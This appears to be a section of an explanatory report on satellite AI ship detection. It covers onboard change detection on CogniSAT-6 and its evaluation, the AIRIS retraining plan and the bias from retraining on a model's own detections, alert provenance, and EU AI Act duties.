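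*In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes software tested on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite with an optical camera. The software compares two images of the same port taken a few days apart. An onboard neural network marks the vessels in each image and records their position, length and width. After the first pass, the satellite sends every detection to the ground through another satellite. After the second, it sends only the vessels it could not match to the first image, on the assumption that a matched vessel has not moved.

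The software gives every possible pair of detections a cost. With the settings used in orbit, this is

$$C = \frac{d}{20\ \text{km}} + \frac{|h_1-h_2|}{0.3\,\bar{h}} + \frac{|w_1-w_2|}{0.3\,\bar{w}}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two positions, $h$ is length, $w$ is width, and a bar marks the average of the two measurements. Suppose a ship measures 200 by 32 metres in one image and 210 by 30 metres in the next, 500 metres away. The cost is 0.025 + 0.163 + 0.215, or about 0.40. The software rules out pairs more than 20 kilometres apart or more than 30% different in size, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total. Later steps estimate the overall shift between the two images, discard pairs that do not follow it, and tighten the limits to one kilometre and 20%.

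Small measurement errors can outweigh large distances in this formula. Another ship of exactly 200 by 32 metres, 5 kilometres away, would have a mismatch score of only 0.25 and could replace the true match. Later steps should reject that pair, but the ship that never moved could then appear in the message as a change.

Castro Traba and colleagues tested the matching on the ground with seven image pairs (999 vessel data points) and in orbit with three pairs (242). They counted a match as "valid" if it joined two detections of similar size in a similar place, even if AIS showed that they were different ships. By this measure, precision and recall were above 0.80 for all but one pair of images. They counted a match as "real" only if both detections were of the same ship, and those scores were considerably lower, particularly in crowded anchorages.

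The stricter measure is usually the relevant one for surveillance. If one tanker leaves an anchorage and another of the same size takes its place, a valid match treats the two as one ship that had not moved. Neither then appears in the second message, although a sanctions officer might have wanted to know about the exchange. The software also drops vessels shorter than 60 metres before matching, which would have excluded every longliner in the Panama case.

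Neither score measures how well the network finds ships in a single image. Some of the individual results are informative, though:

- Off Dakar, the software matched 8 of 10 ships confirmed by AIS and also paired one vessel that was not broadcasting.
- At Port Said in February 2026, 9 of its 11 matches were correct, but it found only 9 of 30 true matches, mainly because cloud hid the others.
- At Piraeus, cloud left it with one of three.

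The Port Said result also needed a repair. The satellite calculates positions with coefficients that engineers work out in advance and upload. For this pair of images, the positions were so inaccurate that the software miscalculated the overlap, and precision and recall were both zero. Castro Traba and colleagues obtained the published result by removing the overlap filter. They could diagnose the fault because they had the images. A duty officer with only a list of coordinates might have concluded that nothing in the port had changed.

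The 242 data points in the orbital test come from only three pairs of images. Cloud and poor positioning affect a whole pair at once, so for such faults the sample size is three. Even if all three pairs had worked perfectly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The test shows that the method can run on a satellite, but not how often a user should trust the result.

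Sending a small image crop with each detection would restore part of the check and add little to the data sent down. A colour crop of 64 by 64 pixels takes about 12 kilobytes before compression, so crops for 50 ships would take about 0.6 megabytes, while the raw images take gigabytes. The crops would not show ships that the model missed, so the satellite would also have to store some full images and send down a random selection when it passes a ground station.

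### Retraining on what the model has found

Japan is testing a satellite ship detector, AIRIS, that engineers can update from the ground. According to *革新的衛星技術実証４号機*, the mission press kit from Japan's space agency, JAXA, AIRIS is meant to detect ships from orbit and send down only the data that people need. Engineers would then retrain the model on those data and send the new version back to the satellite.

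Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (MHI) built AIRIS and launched it on a JAXA satellite in December 2025. MHI's *Onboard AI-Based Object Detector Utilizing a Next-Generation Space-Grade MPU "AIRIS" Successfully Detects* (2026) reports that AIRIS had detected ships from orbit by May. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and describes the retraining and the update as future work. JAXA planned a two-month start-up phase followed by 13 months of regular operation, so the demonstration should last until about March 2027.

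Sending down only selected parts of an image could limit which errors retraining can fix. MHI (2024) explains that the model selects only the parts that contain vessels, and that engineers retrain it on those parts. If the model mistakes a wave for a ship, the image of the wave is sent down and a person can correct the label, but if it misses a ship, nobody on the ground receives the pixels.

For example, if a satellite's model detected 90% of steel ships and 20% of wooden boats, and the satellite flew over 500 of each, it would send down images of 450 steel ships and 100 wooden boats. Wooden boats would then make up 18% of the new ship examples instead of half. The 400 wooden boats the model missed would be the most useful examples for retraining it. MHI does not discuss this problem, but also sending down a random sample of the areas the model rejected would reduce it.

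Services on the ground face a similar problem when nobody reviews most of their alerts. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are ships. Analysts open the 200 with the highest scores and find 180 ships. The other 800 contain 420 ships, but nobody looks. The developer then has to decide what to do with those 800:

| Treatment of the 800 unreviewed alerts | Estimated precision | Effect on retraining |
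|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 98% | 380 false alarms become examples of ships |
| Count them as false | 18% | 420 ships become examples of empty sea |
| Leave them out | 90% | the model sees mostly easy ships |
| Check a random 80 and weight each by ten | about 60%, give or take 9 points | hard cases enter the training data |

Only the random check gives an estimate close to the true precision of 60%. It takes 80 extra reviews, or about 13 minutes at ten seconds each. Counting unreviewed alerts as correct is especially risky, because each retrained model would learn the previous model's false alarms and could then repeat them with higher scores.

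Patrol results add a geographical bias. Crews fly where there are alerts, so most confirmed examples come from waters where the detector already works. A few flights on routes chosen in advance would provide examples from elsewhere.

### Who knows what about an alert

Tracing the cause of a bad alert is difficult when the relevant facts are spread over several organisations. The division usually looks something like this, though one body may fill several roles:

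| Party | Knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Image provider | condition of the sensor, processing version, position errors | which alerts came from the image |
| Model developer | training data, test results, known failures | what a patrol found |
| Integrator | gaps in AIS, matching rules, map masks, review history | why the detector gave a certain score |
| User | results at sea, local conditions, cost of errors | most of the above |

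When a patrol finds no ship at the reported position, the integrator may know that the AIS feed was down, and the image provider may know that the positions were off by a kilometre. If nobody combines these facts with the crew's report, the developer may wrongly label the image "no ship" and retrain the model on that label.

A good alert carries enough information for the parties to find out what happened. For the longliner in the closed reserve, the record could contain these invented entries:

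| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image | satellite, time, processing version, crop, link to the full scene |
| Model | detector 4.2, threshold 0.80, in use since 3 March |
| Score | 0.88; about 7 in 10 past alerts near this score were ships |
| AIS | no match; last message from this area 12 minutes before the image |
| Known limits | finds few boats under 15 metres; turbines built since March not yet mapped |
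| Review | one analyst, crop only |
| Corrections | contact address, reply within five days |

The SatShipAI output files that Nasios and Vogklis describe include positions, type scores, lengths and image crops, but no model version. That mattered little while the model stayed the same. In a service that updates its model, an officer who sees twice as many alerts in April as in March needs to know whether the model changed.

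The service should also keep the original alerts after a model update. Running the new model over the archive may change a score or remove a detection, but a court reviewing a boarding will want to know what the officer saw at the time.

When an alert turns out to be wrong, the correction has to reach both the developer, who needs it for training, and everyone who received the alert. Telling recipients is particularly important when an integrator has attached a dark-vessel detection to a named ship's history, since a bank or port may later read that history without seeing the image.

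### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and most ship detectors probably fall outside that class. Its Annex III lists the relevant uses, and the entries for law enforcement and border control are mainly about people:

- In law enforcement, the list covers lie detectors, profiling, estimates of whether a person will offend or become a victim, and systems that judge the reliability of evidence in criminal cases.
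- In migration and border control, it covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, help with asylum and visa decisions, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people.

On a plain reading, a detector that marks possible fishing vessels does none of these things. Using one to look for migrant boats, as a border agency might, is less clear, because that purpose could count as detecting people. Annex III also covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, so software that ranked alerts for a rescue service might qualify.

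The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. A navy's own submarine watch would be exempt, but the same product would fall under the Act if a fisheries ministry also used it. The Act can also cover a developer outside the EU if somebody uses the system's output inside the EU.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logs, instructions that state accuracy and known limits, human oversight that accounts for automation bias, and monitoring after release. Users must keep the logs they control for at least six months and report risks to the provider. If a system keeps learning in service, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. Retraining a model on its own detections creates this risk.

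These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A ministry that wants model versions, image crops and advance notice of updates should therefore write them into its contract with the service.
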